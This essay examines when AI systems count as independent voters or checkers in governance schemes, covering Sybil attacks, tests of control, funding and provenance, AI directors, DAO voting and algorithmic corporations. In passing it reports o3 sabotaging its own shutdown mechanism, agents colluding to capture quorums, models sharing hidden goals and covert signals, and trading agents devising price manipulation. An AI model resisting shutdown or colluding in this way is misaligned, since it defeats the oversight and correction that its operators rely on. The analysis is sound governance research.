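# When two AI systems count as independent: tests of control, funding and provenance in governance schemes

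## What is being counted, and why the number matters

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence give AI systems a vote, a seat on a board, or a duty to check another system's work. The safeguards in these schemes depend on the number of separate decision-makers, because a second approval adds protection only when it comes from a second decision-maker. That is hard to establish with AI systems. One company can run many copies of the same model under different names. Rival companies can build their products on the same model, and systems with no visible link can still make the same mistakes.

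An AI system here means a model (the trained network) together with the instructions, memory and tools it runs with. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can change its instructions or switch it off. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for. One company can fill all three roles.

Suppose five AI systems vote on payments from a shared fund, and a motion needs three votes to pass. One developer runs three of the systems, and two unrelated firms run one each. The nominal count, meaning the number of systems on the register before anyone tests their independence, is five. But the developer decides every result with 60 per cent of the votes. If it instructs its three systems to approve a payment to its own subsidiary, the payment goes through however the other two vote. A higher threshold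 only partly solves this. If a motion needs four votes, the developer needs one ally to pass it but can still block any motion alone, because the other firms have only two votes. Giving each party one vote would leave three voters, none of whom could pass a motion alone.

### How one model becomes many systems

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that forms the core of a model. Anyone who has the file can load it onto any number of machines, and each running copy handles its own tasks. The operator can make the copies differ by giving them different instructions, different tools or separate memories (notes that persist from task to task). Fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, changes the weights themselves. Someone who reads only the answers may take the resulting systems for unrelated products.

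*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, a forum post on AI safety, distinguishes several relations that people confuse when counting AIs. Under "pretrain identity", all models fine-tuned from one pretraining run (the long initial training) are the same AI. Under "parameter identity", any change to the weights makes a different one. Two systems can also share a memory, or a reward during training, and some of these relations can hold without the others. For example, models from two rival companies could take turns in one conversation while the training procedure rewards them as a single player. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise AI characters, cites six coherent ways of drawing the boundary of an AI self: the weights, the single running instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the system with its surrounding software.

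*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of counting AI systems with the example of a home assistant. To speed up an internet connection, the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the household learns that its network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The assistant and its copies could count as one actor or as eighteen. A governance scheme does not have to settle that question in general, as long as it uses the count that makes its own safeguard work.

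Extra AI systems cost almost nothing to register. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a design for a knowledge base maintained by AI agents, points out that an operator can create thousands of agent identities with a short program, whereas each additional human voter must be another person. The design gives each newcomer only a minimal voting weight, so *m* fake identities add at most about *m* times that minimum. But the total is not capped, so enough newcomers can outweigh established members, and a waiting period only delays a patient attacker. The paper therefore recommends registration costs at the operator level. Agents already far outnumber the people known to be behind them on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind its more than 1.5 million agents, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*,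 a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026).

In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one party registers many identities to gain the influence of many parties. The term comes from Douceur's paper on peer-to-peer networks. *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguishes an entity (the party that acts) from an identity (the name under which others know it). These networks often copy a file or a computation to several participants so that one bad participant can do little harm. If one entity holds several identities, the user may pick that entity several times and get no protection.

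Douceur also asked whether participants could detect one attacker posing as many without a trusted authority to certify identities. They could set every identity a task, such as a hard computational puzzle, that uses up a scarce resource. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ten identities. If the tests happen one after another, it can present any number, because the same machines do the work each time. Letting existing members vouch for new ones isn't enough either, since an attacker with enough accepted identities can vouch for the rest. His proofs leave an exception for networks in which everyone has nearly equal resources and all tests run simultaneously. That exception is of little use for AI systems, because applicants may range from the owner of a data centre to someone renting a single machine.

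*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, describes a Sybil attack as a swarm of distinct identities that are each "individually-valid". The credentials need not be forged, so an inspector who examines them one at a time finds nothing wrong. In puppeteering, a related abuse, the participants are real and distinct, but one party controls their votes or accounts.

### What the count is for

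A vote or a quorum (the minimum number of participants for a valid decision) needs, above all, protection against one party directing enough members to decide alone. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes this failure as capturing the quorum, where harmful proposals pass through correct procedure without the attacker compromising any single component. It recommends writing diversity of operators, jurisdictions and implementations into the rules. Whether members must also reason differently depends on the purpose of the vote. If each system represents a principal's interests, two principals are entitled to two votes even when they want the same thing. But when members pool their judgement on a question of fact, agreement caused by a shared flaw is weak evidence that they are right.

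When one system checks another, the two can only count as one system or two, but the demands for independence are stricter. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard for human supervisors of AI laboratories from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. In practice, the test is who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. The same test applies to an AI checker, since an operator who can switch it off or rewrite its instructions can dismiss it. An AI checker may also share an origin with the system it checks, for example if it is a fine-tuned version of the same model. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* argues that models with a common training history are more likely to share hidden bad goals and may find it easier to exchange covert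 signals. The post offers these as reasons for caution and reports no experiment.

Using several systems protects against error only if they tend to err on different questions. Suppose five systems decide by majority vote, and each errs on one question in ten, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong on about 0.9 per cent of questions. If three of the five are instead copies that always err together, they decide every vote. The panel then errs on 10 per cent of questions, as often as one system alone, and the other two members add cost without improving accuracy.

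A cap on each party's voting share works only if the administrator knows who owns each system. If the rule is merely that no member may hold more than 20 per cent of the votes, the developer in the five-member panel keeps its 60 per cent, because each of its three systems holds exactly 20. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, states a different cap, under which the combined voting weight of all AI agents must stay below a fixed fraction of the total. It adds that no current DAO (an organisation whose members vote through blockchain software) enforces such a cap. To apply it, an administrator must know which voters are AI systems; a cap per party also requires knowing who owns each one. The survey's formal condition for agent identity would not provide that information, because it requires only that no two agents have the same identifier. An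 operator with a thousand agents under a thousand identifiers would satisfy it.

### Two meanings of independence

Two systems have independence of control if no single party can direct both. They have statistical independence if knowing whether one is wrong on a question doesn't help predict whether the other is. If two statistically independent systems are each wrong on a tenth of all questions, both are wrong on a hundredth of them.

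If two rival insurers each download the same openly published model to assess claims, neither can instruct the other's system and the developer cannot alter either copy, but both systems will tend to misread the same documents. If the insurers instead rented the model over the internet, the developer could alter both systems at once, so their independence of control would also be in doubt. Even different models share errors. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time.

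The reverse case is a single organisation that builds a panel from several developers' models. Reid and colleagues recommend such a mix to organisations that run all their own agents, as a remedy for false consensus, where agents agree on a shared mistake. Mixing models makes the errors less alike, but the organisation can still order every member to approve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI judges (models that grade other models' answers), found that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed in training did not eliminate shared errors. A panel may therefore provide only as much information as a much smaller number of fully independent voters. This smaller number is called the effective number of votes, and it was about 2.2 for the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

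### Two ways to miscount

A false merge counts two independent systems as one, and a false split counts one decision-maker as two. Arbel and colleagues use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show how each error affects a system of penalties. In one version, the twins are indifferent to each other, but the authorities blame Anna for whatever either does. This false merge gives Betty no reason to behave. In the other version, each twin is content as long as one of them gets her way. Treating them as separate is then a false split, because Anna will confess to Betty's wrongdoing and take the punishment while Betty carries on for both.

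In a vote, a false split gives one party extra weight, and a false merge takes a vote from someone entitled to it. A stricter rule usually reduces one error but increases the other. If a scheme merged all systems with any common supplier, few Sybil attacks would succeed, but a panel whose members all ran on one popular model would count as a single voter, even if their principals were hostile to one another. Arbel and colleagues think systems should be grouped by their goals. Goals are difficult to observe, so the four tests below use evidence that is easier to find.

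### Four tests

Under a control test, two systems count as one if the same party can direct both. The evidence is ownership records, contracts, and the accounts and keys that let someone change a system's instructions or shut it down. Operators and the companies that host their systems hold most of this evidence, and some of it is in public company registers. Reid and colleagues propose an identity infrastructure that binds each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to one person. This would reveal control that is held openly, but not a private agreement between two principals.

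A funding test counts two systems as one, or reduces their combined weight, if they depend on the same source of money or computing. Investors, lenders and cloud providers hold the evidence, such as records of shareholdings, loan terms and computing bills. This dependence can matter even if no instructions pass between the parties. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions while Andersen approved its accounts. Financial dependence varies in degree, so a funding test needs a threshold above which a shared investor counts.

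The provenance test counts systems as one, or gives them less weight, if their models share a training origin. The best evidence is the models' weights and training records, but developers may keep these secret, leaving outsiders with only the models' answers. A shared origin does predict shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) compared 21 configurations of AI judges on product data and found that the correlation between their errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Since the correlation across families is still well above zero, passing this test would not establish statistical independence.

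A decision-history test compares two systems' past decisions and counts the systems as two only if their records diverge enough. The scheme usually holds these records already and can use them without anyone's cooperation, but a newly registered system has none. *Fortytwo* (2025), a design for a network of AI nodes that rank one another's answers, tracks how often each node places another in the top half. In a network of ten, random ranking would produce a rate of about 56 per cent, and *Fortytwo* treats a much higher rate as a sign of possible collusion. A node that gives consistently good answers will also earn high rates from honest nodes, so the rate alone cannot distinguish collusion from merit. An operator who knows the test can also instruct its systems to disagree on unimportant votes and agree on the important ones.

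## Proposals that give AI systems votes or seats: the Gardener Federation, AI directors and blockchain voting

A scheme that gives AI systems votes or seats needs a rule for deciding when two of them count as one. The three schemes below mostly use tests that are easier to check. The Gardener Federation, a draft constitution, limits market shares and the proportion of AI candidates. Supporters of AI directors on company boards look at a director's ties to management, and blockchain designers give each voter a unique identifier. One developer could meet all of these requirements while controlling several of the systems.

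### The Gardener Federation

The Gardener Federation is an unreviewed constitution for a world in which humans and advanced AI systems share institutions. Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, drafted it in sessions with five chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. He accepts that nobody could put it into operation today. Humans keep most of the votes, and *Genesis Ledger v1.1* (Assis, 2026) sets the quorum at two-thirds of a human council. AI systems get a registered status, a few approval powers and places on the list of candidates for an emergency office.

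A registered AI system records the commitments it operates under. If an order would breach them, the system can submit a cryptographic proof of the breach, which forces a review by the Technical Advocacy Bureau, the Federation's internal opposition. Assis describes this right as "not a vote or a veto". The number of systems matters less here than in a vote because one valid proof is enough to force a review, although duplicate proofs could overload the bureau. Assis concedes that large language models cannot honestly produce formal proofs, so it is unclear which AI systems could use this right.

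The count matters much more for the emergency office. In an existential crisis, a single "Warden" would hold almost unlimited operational power for 72 hours. Assis's *Article XI — The Dormant Warden Protocol* opens the office to any human or AI entity "capable of independent decision-making" that has a valid registration. The Federation's ledger software picks the Warden at random from a list of seven to twenty candidates. AI systems may fill at most 40 per cent of the list, which allows two on a list of seven and eight on a list of twenty.

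Suppose one developer's model runs all eight AI candidates on a list of twenty. Each candidate has a 5 per cent chance of taking office, so the model has a 40 per cent chance. The 40 per cent limit applies to AI systems as a group, so one developer can fill all of it. The human members who ratify the list would not notice this, because they vote on anonymous profiles drawn from simulated crises. The bureau that recruits the candidates might know who built them, but the article does not require it to check.

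If the Warden is an AI system, a "heterogeneous" pair of other systems monitors it for the whole 72 hours. "Heterogeneous" could mean that the two monitors differ from each other or that both differ from the Warden. The article's term "cross-model" suggests different models, but two models with different names can come from the same pretraining run. Assis leaves the criteria for choosing pairs to a separate protocol appendix, so the article gives no test for whether systems differ.

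The evidence needed to declare an emergency raises a similar problem. The article calls for three "non-colluding" oracles (services that feed outside data to a blockchain) and two independent attestations from the Technical Advocacy Bureau's models. It doesn't define "non-colluding", though for one type of crisis it specifies an academic source, a civic source and an AI-derived source. But a university, a charity and an AI service could all take their figures from the same satellite operator, and any error in those figures would then affect all three without any collusion. If the bureau runs both models, as the wording suggests, a control test would count their two attestations as one.

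The Federation is more specific about separating the bureau from the body it challenges, an AI node that models planetary risks. Assis (2026), in *The Gardener Federation v1.1*, gives the bureau its own endowment and tells it to rebuild the node's models from other data. These are real safeguards, and they come closer to a funding test and a provenance test than anything else in the dossier. But they cover only this relationship, and the bureau could still build its version on the same underlying model as the node.

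The dossier also bars any oracle or provider from holding more than 20 per cent of the market. The Federation would therefore need at least five providers, but one parent company could own all five. The dossier doesn't specify whether to add their shares together. In his forum post, Assis mentions a 25 per cent "anti-capture clause" that would limit the companies best able to build the Federation's infrastructure. The post doesn't explain what the percentage measures or when two companies count as one, so it's unclear from the post whether the clause would apply to a group of affiliated companies.

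The dossier relies on unique identity tokens, non-transferable reputations and vouching by existing members to guard against Sybil attacks. Unique tokens stop two parties from sharing an identity, but one party can still hold two tokens. Fake members can vouch for other fake members, a weakness that Douceur identified. Reputation at least slows the attack, because the attacker has to build one for each identity.

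The same gap appears in Assis's list of twenty founding validators, the organisations that would confirm entries in the ledger. The list gives each validator's region and sector but not its owner or funder. It marks all twenty as active, although the Federation exists only on paper. The twenty include a Brazilian ministry and an institute in São Paulo. If the ministry funded the institute, the list would still show one government body and one academic body, and the Federation would count both towards the 60 per cent of validators needed to activate a Warden.

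Assis presents the drafting as a demonstration of the Federation's method, with each chatbot representing a distinct point of view. The ledger lists the five as separate signatories. Microsoft built Copilot largely on models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, so the five might count as four under a provenance test. They might count as one under a control test, because Assis conducted all the sessions. Yet on one important question, how probable a collapse within 72 hours must be before emergency powers apply, the widest recorded disagreement was between ChatGPT and Copilot. According to Assis, Copilot proposed 0.55 and ChatGPT 0.75 to 0.80, while Claude favoured 0.75. One answer from each system is too little to form a decision history, but the answers suggest that systems with a probable common origin can still disagree.

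### AI systems as independent directors

Company boards include independent directors, whose job is to judge the managers without being beholden to them. *Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li, 2024) proposes that AI systems could do this job. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another's interest, and Li would extend such duties to AI systems capable of human-like decisions. Li starts from the problem that truly independent humans are hard to find, which reforms such as term limits and external audits have not solved.

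Formal tests of a director's independence check for financial relationships, family ties and recent employment. Resnick, in *The Independence Illusion*, argues that directors can pass all of these and still defer to management, because management approved their appointment and they move in the same social circles. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, judge such ties case by case. Joint ownership of a private aeroplane was enough to cast doubt on independence in one case, and a fifty-year friendship combined with financial dependence was enough in another. In the second case, the state's Supreme Court criticised the lower court for looking at each tie separately. But an ordinary friendship within a social circle does not disqualify a director. Resnick thinks an AI system could meet the standard better than a human, because it has no friends and no career to protect.

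All of these tests measure a director's independence from management, not from other directors, because two human directors are clearly two people. On a board with several AI directors, the first thing to establish would be whether they are separate from one another.

Critics of AI directors have concentrated on other problems. Li responds to the objections that AI systems are biased and opaque, and considers keeping a human involved in their decisions. Resnick accepts that an AI director may reflect its designers' biases, but argues that engineers can audit and correct an AI system, whereas disclosure rules do not cure a human director's loyalty to friends. This is a fair reply when a board has one AI director. If one vendor supplies three, the ability to correct them becomes a risk, because a single update could change three votes.

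Resnick's own example shows the risk of running several AI directors on the same model. Jack Dorsey's company Block paid $300 million for a struggling music service owned by his friend Jay-Z, and a court dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit while calling the purchase a terrible business decision. The friendship would not have influenced three AI directors. But if all three ran on the same commercially available model, the managers could have rented that model and rewritten their board paper until it recommended the deal. They would have had to persuade three human directors individually. Different instructions might make the three AI directors harder to predict, but an argument that misleads one copy of a model has a good chance of misleading the others.

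The vendor may also depend on the managers. If the company buys other software from it, the vendor has a reason to supply directors who cause no trouble. Management would probably also choose the vendor, which is Resnick's complaint about human directors. In the algorithmic corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose, AI systems would instead decide which others to admit. A board could deal with part of this problem by applying the existing tests to the vendor and checking whether it has a financial relationship with the company or with another director's vendor. Following the Delaware court, the board should consider these ties together, since a shared investor and a shared cloud provider may each look harmless alone.

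For now the question is hypothetical in Delaware, where a director must be a natural person. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, argues that such requirements should change because AI directors offer benefits that humans cannot and the usual justifications for the rule fail. Reddy (2025), in *Corporate Boards*, sees a threat to directors' duties and accountability under Indian company law. If several AI directors shared a vendor, and a court found a fault in the vendor's model and suspended it, the board would lose all of those directors at once and might no longer have a quorum.

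Some proposals avoid the problem by counting people instead of systems. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI representatives that each learn one shareholder's preferences and vote on their behalf. Ten thousand representatives from one vendor would still represent ten thousand shareholders, so the common vendor does not by itself make the count wrong. But the paper also expresses the hope that the representatives will come to predict how shareholders would vote with more time and knowledge. The vendor's model would have to supply that extra judgement, and any slant in the model would affect all ten thousand votes.

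### AI voters on blockchains

Members' voting weight in a DAO (a blockchain-run organisation) usually depends on how many tokens they hold. Xia and colleagues report that participation is low and power is concentrated. One study they cite found average participation of 6.3 per cent, with the top tenth of voters holding 76.2 per cent of voting power. Another found that as few as three to five voters could decide most votes in Compound and Uniswap, two large financial DAOs. AI voters could raise participation, since they can read every proposal at little expense, but a few operators could also use them to concentrate power further.

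The survey's answer is its limit on AI agents' combined voting power (equation 10). If *W*(AI) is the combined weight of the AI voters and *W*(all) is the weight of all voters, humans included, then

*W*(AI) ≤ τ × *W*(all)

where τ is a fraction that the DAO chooses. With τ at 0.2 and human voters holding a weight of 800, AI agents could hold at most 200, which is a fifth of the new total of 1,000. The limit treats those 200 votes in the same way whether they belong to one operator or to two hundred.

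Low human turnout weakens the limit. If the AI agents in this example always vote and humans use only 6.3 per cent of their voting weight, the agents cast 200 votes and the humans about 50. The agents then cast 80 per cent of the votes while staying within a 20 per cent limit. To prevent this, a DAO would have to apply the limit to votes cast or require a minimum human turnout.

An AI agent that passes for a human weakens the limit further, because its weight counts toward the total on the right of the formula but not toward the AI weight on the left. Xia and colleagues trace this problem to identity. Blockchain software could in principle enforce their condition that identifiers be unique (equation 4), but they write that resisting Sybil attacks is harder. They list this as an open problem and conclude that no current standard guarantees that AI voters "can be counted as distinct entities".

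Two proposed standards for Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, provide for registering AI agents. ERC-8004 sets up registers of agents' identities, reputations and validations. ERC-8126 lets agents register themselves, verifies some of their attributes and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. According to the survey, an adversary could still create several identities under ERC-8126. The two standards also lack a common format for identities, so anyone who added up the agents registered under each could count the same agent twice.

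Methods for proving that an account belongs to a unique human don't work for AI systems, because they depend on biometric data or social connections. In their survey, Xia and colleagues suggest three possible substitutes: model fingerprints, statements from operators, and deposits of money. Fingerprints would count unrelated operators as one if they used the same popular model. Operators' statements would work only if someone checked them, and Xia and colleagues want to avoid relying on a single registrar. Deposits would make extra identities expensive, but a wealthy operator could pay for many of them.

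How much an operator gains from extra identities depends on the voting rule. If each token carries one vote, an operator with 100 tokens has 100 votes however many accounts it uses. Under quadratic voting, *n* votes cost *n*² tokens, so 100 tokens buy 10 votes from one account but 100 votes when spread over a hundred accounts. A rule meant to restrain wealthy voters therefore gives an advantage to anyone who can create accounts cheaply, and AI agents make that easier. The survey cites research confirming that quadratic voting is open to Sybil attacks.

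ERC-8033, another draft standard, has a council of several agents answer questions for a blockchain. According to the survey, it combines deposits with a commit-reveal procedure, in which each member submits a sealed answer and opens it later. This stops members from copying one another during the vote, but one operator could still give three members the same instructions beforehand, and three copies of one model may well give the same answer without any instructions. The deposits might not deter such an operator either. If the council rewarded members for agreeing with the majority, an operator with three of five seats could collect the reward for a false answer.

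Researchers have so far tested AI voters mainly on past decisions. In the largest evaluation in Xia and colleagues' survey, AI agents voted on 3,383 old proposals from eight DAOs, and their votes agreed closely with the real outcomes. This is encouraging for using a single agent as an adviser, but if every agent approximates the typical voter, a hundred of them add more votes for the typical view and very little information. Xia and colleagues found no measurements of agreement between AI and human decisions under attack, and they call collusion between agents to manipulate governance "completely unexplored".

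In early 2025, *Proposal: Decentralizing the Internet Computer NNS by Allocating Voting Power to AIs* suggested giving AI systems votes in the Network Nervous System, through which token holders govern the Internet Computer, a working blockchain. It would recognise AI participants as "independent voting entities" if they were open-source, followed published policies, had suitable economic incentives and could read the code of proposed upgrades. These criteria do not mention a common developer or operator, so different models could easily count as independent even if they shared one. Voting power would come from an agent's record, from tokens locked up in its support and from humans who delegated their votes to it, so one agent could end up deciding for thousands of people.

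The first version would consult models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and process their answers in secure hardware to prevent tampering. But secure hardware only shows that the intended program ran, and whoever writes the instructions for all the models can still influence every vote. In the discussion below the *Proposal*, one supporter offered the reassurance that humans would control the prompts, but did not say which humans. The supporter also observed that DFINITY, the foundation behind the Internet Computer, controls the code repository. Another comment suggested that DFINITY fine-tune a model to analyse code updates, which would mean that DFINITY had trained the voter that judges changes to DFINITY's own code.

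## Ownership as the boundary: the algorithmic corporation

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues propose counting companies, whereas blockchain designers count identifiers and company boards count seats. People would own a new kind of company, AI systems would run it, and the law would treat every act under its name as the act of one legal person. Arbel and colleagues designed the scheme so that victims would know whom to sue, but it may give the wrong number of votes even if it works for lawsuits.

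### Which AI did it?

In the home-assistant example that opens the paper, the logs show that an agent calling itself a particular build of the assistant approved the connection to the defence contractor's network, but nobody admits to running that build. The cheap agents the assistant sent out no longer exist, and the mapping service they consulted claims it only passes on users' data. The example raises the question of how many AI actors took part. The assistant's copies started out identical, but each has its own task and memory. Another company's model was also involved, and it could be a further actor, or part of the same one if it worked closely enough with the copies.

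Arbel and colleagues split the problem in two. Thin identity ties an AI system's act to a human principal, much as banks must know which customer is behind a payment. This can be difficult even when nobody meant harm, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability and would prefer its acts to be hard to trace. In a malicious variant of the example, a user removes a model's safeguards and tells it to take over home networks. The model starts fifteen open-source agents, which set a trap for an innocent household's assistant. Anyone enforcing the law would need to find the user, but the logs would point to the assistant.

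Thick identity sorts AI systems into stable units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. To show why the law needs this as well, the authors imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage in a country that can punish only Walmart. The company may have had no way of knowing about the plan, but the employee knew and could have prevented the deaths by not carrying it out. A careful principal may be just as unable to foresee what an AI agent will do, because the agent's goals come from several rounds of training, the operator's instructions and the user's request, and no single person controls all of these. The authors cite trading agents that developed a price-manipulation scheme nobody had asked for.

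They use "goal" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. If a system keeps working towards a result and changes course when one route becomes expensive, a penalty can steer it, whether or not it feels anything. This answers the objection that they treat software as human, but it makes counting systems harder because, as they acknowledge, two systems can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

The right unit may also vary between models. In experiments by Palisade Research that Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-concern to their copies. The evidence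 is thin, since the change of wording affected only o3 and the warning about copies had a smaller effect. But if they are right, no single rule, such as counting every copy separately, would suit all models.

Earlier work dealt mainly with thin identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers, an approach that Arbel and colleagues say could solve thin identity but not thick. An investigator can use an identifier to find a responsible person, but not to tell whether two systems have the same goal.

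### How the corporation works

The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a legal person, so like an ordinary company it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It continues to exist even if all its parts are replaced, so a victim can still sue it after the agents that caused the harm have disappeared.

The owners of an algorithmic corporation would have to be identifiable humans. They would have to disclose their ownership when they form the company, and a later sale would take effect only once they had recorded it publicly. The preferred rule is limited liability, under which owners can normally lose only what they have put in. Courts could still make the owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") if the company had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud.

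When an A-corp is created, one or more AI systems receive its secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. An act has legal effect for the company only if it carries a certificate made with the key. Any act that carries one binds the company, which is a stricter rule than in ordinary company law. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not escape it by blaming one of its AI systems, because the law would recognise no AI actor below the level of the company.

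The keyholder can delegate by issuing tokens, or digital permissions with limits. In the home-network example, one copy of the assistant might be allowed to read the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. The other company's model would get a read-only token. Since each act carries a signature, an investigator could trace it from the token to the main key, and then to the company and its owner, without having to decide whether two copies were the same agent.

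Outsiders would check signatures against a public registry that lists each A-corp and its public keys, which can confirm a signature without revealing the secret key. Web browsers check websites in a similar way. The registry could also record permissions. If an agent may commit the company to no more than $10,000, for example, a larger transaction would fail the check.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would join voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to choose a registered one. Some agents will present false credentials, some customers prefer to deal anonymously, and others would rather not ask for credentials. They therefore want the law to require registration of AI systems that take economically significant actions, and to require businesses to check those systems' credentials. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance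 and healthcare.

Argentina has come close to creating such companies without a system for identifying them. In May 2026 the government announced a bill that would recognise "automated companies", which run their ordinary business without human staff. According to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, these companies would be liable with their own assets for damage caused by their AI agents. The bill would also have allowed boards made up of AI agents, as researchers at the University of Buenos Aires note in iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib object that the bill contains no registry of keys and no duty to disclose the real owners, so a victim may be unable to find out which company's agents did the damage. In August the leader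 of the government's bloc in the Senate said the bloc would seek to require responsible humans, which would help with thin identity. The bill was still before the Senate when iProfesional reported on it.

Other legal scholars also want acts to be traceable to someone responsible, though not all of them want a new legal person. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, argues that existing law lacks the means to identify responsible actors and trace authority when agents act. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) rejects bare personhood for AI because it would supply a name but no representative, assets or way to stop the activity. The article instead proposes registration, proof of financial responsibility and a power to suspend, borrowed from the rules for aircraft, ships and drones. The A-corp has most of these features, so the disagreement is mainly about thick identity.

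### The resource argument

Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems to group themselves by their goals, which registration alone would not make them do. They expect this because any agent needs money and computing power, whatever its goals, and A-corps would hold both. A keyholder that gives a system with different goals full access may lose everything to it, with no legal remedy, so it has reason to share the main key only with systems whose goals it trusts.

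Suppose help from a second system is worth $20,000 to the keyholder, but the second system will divert $100,000 instead of helping if its goals differ. Sharing the key pays only if the chance of different goals is below one in six. If the keyholder instead issues a token with a $10,000 limit for the same help, sharing pays as long as that chance is below two in three. Full control should therefore stay with systems that share a goal, while systems with other goals can do limited work.

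Copies do not automatically qualify for full control. In the paper's example, a copy of the assistant that wants all copies together to help users and improve the lives of farm animals could safely share the key with an identical copy. But if it wants to do these things *itself*, an identical copy is a rival, because that copy also wants to do them itself. Different instructions can also divide copies, for example if one has to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The keyholder could start the other copy on a small task, such as finding a car to the airport, and extend its permissions as it came to trust the copy.

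The authors rely on selection to deal with keyholders' mistakes. If two systems with opposed goals both get full access, each has reason to spend the company's money before the other does, and it soon runs out. Better-organised companies survive, and users learn which models run them well. In their post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the authors write that the survivors will "by definition" have cohered around stable goals.

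That conclusion is too strong, because survival only shows that a company can pay its bills. A badly organised A-corp could last for years if it had a rich owner or a profitable patent. The argument rests mostly on an analogy with human firms, and on an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. The simulation tests whether penalties can influence a model, not whether many systems will sort themselves into companies by goal.

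Selection is also slow. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a critique of the A-corp, argues that it penalizes harm after the event instead of preventing it. The paper also disputes that agents are stable enough to classify, since how intentionally an agent acts can change within a single task. It proposes adjusting liability to the agent's state at the moment of harm and tracing responsibility to whoever set the harmful objective. But it would keep the registry, which suggests that the thin half of the proposal could work without the thick half.

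### One owner with ten corporations

If one person owns ten A-corps, the registry shows ten legal persons. Arbel and colleagues mention the worry that AI systems will multiply A-corps, and reply that registration and capital cost money and that splitting up gets in the way of the work. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. This is a good reason not to expect millions of companies, but a vote may require only three. If registration cost $1,000 and each company needed $10,000 of capital, nine extra companies would cost $9,000 in fees, which is little compared with control of a fund worth millions. The owner would still own the $90,000 of capital.

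Splitting also weakens the penalties. Suppose the owner has $1 million and one of the companies causes $500,000 of damage. A single company holding all the money could pay in full. If the owner had divided the money equally among ten companies, the victim would recover $100,000 unless a court pierced the veil, and the other nine could carry on with the same project. The paper argues that courts should be quick to pierce the veil when owners manipulate the corporate form, and this case shows why. It also promises to address the problem of criminals who switch identities, but its chapter on objections covers only anthropomorphism, sudden betrayal by AI systems and the loss of human power.

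The resource argument itself suggests that the ten companies are not independent. If control of an agent's resources gives leverage over the agent, the owner has leverage over all ten managers. According to a footnote in the paper, an owner could take out a company's assets as dividends and close it down. An AI manager whose computing budget depends on the owner has reason to vote as the owner wishes, even without being told to.

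Counting owners instead of companies would solve the simplest version of this problem if the administrator of the vote could see who the owners were. The paper is ambiguous about whether that would be possible. It calls for public records of ownership changes, but it also compares A-corp credentials to a credit card, where the merchant checks that the card is valid and the bank withholds the customer's identity unless a legal process requires disclosure. That arrangement would not be enough for a vote, because the administrator needs the owners' names before admitting the voters.

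Even a complete list of owners would miss some forms of control. A keyholder may grant permissions to another A-corp, so one A-corp could run a second that has a different owner, and the same management would then cast both votes. A registry that also recorded permissions could expose this arrangement, but not a private promise between the owners. Competition authorities look for influence short of ownership when they review mergers, and a voting scheme would need a similar test.

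### Two owners with the same model

The opposite problem arises when two unrelated owners use the same model. Their A-corps have separate money and keys, and each owner answers for its own company, so they are clearly two for the purposes of a lawsuit. Whether they are two agents in the thick sense depends on the goals of the model's copies. If both copies have the goal of making farm animals better off, regardless of which copy achieves it, they may support the same animal-welfare measure against both owners' wishes. Penalizing one company would deter little if the other could keep supporting the measure.

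Arbel and colleagues expect competition to reduce this danger. Systems that care about their own company should run it better, so over time a system's goals should attach to its company instead of to all copies of the model. But competition may also spread one model across the economy, because rival owners have good reason to choose the same model if they learn that it runs companies best. Their A-corps could then have opposed interests and still make the same mistakes.

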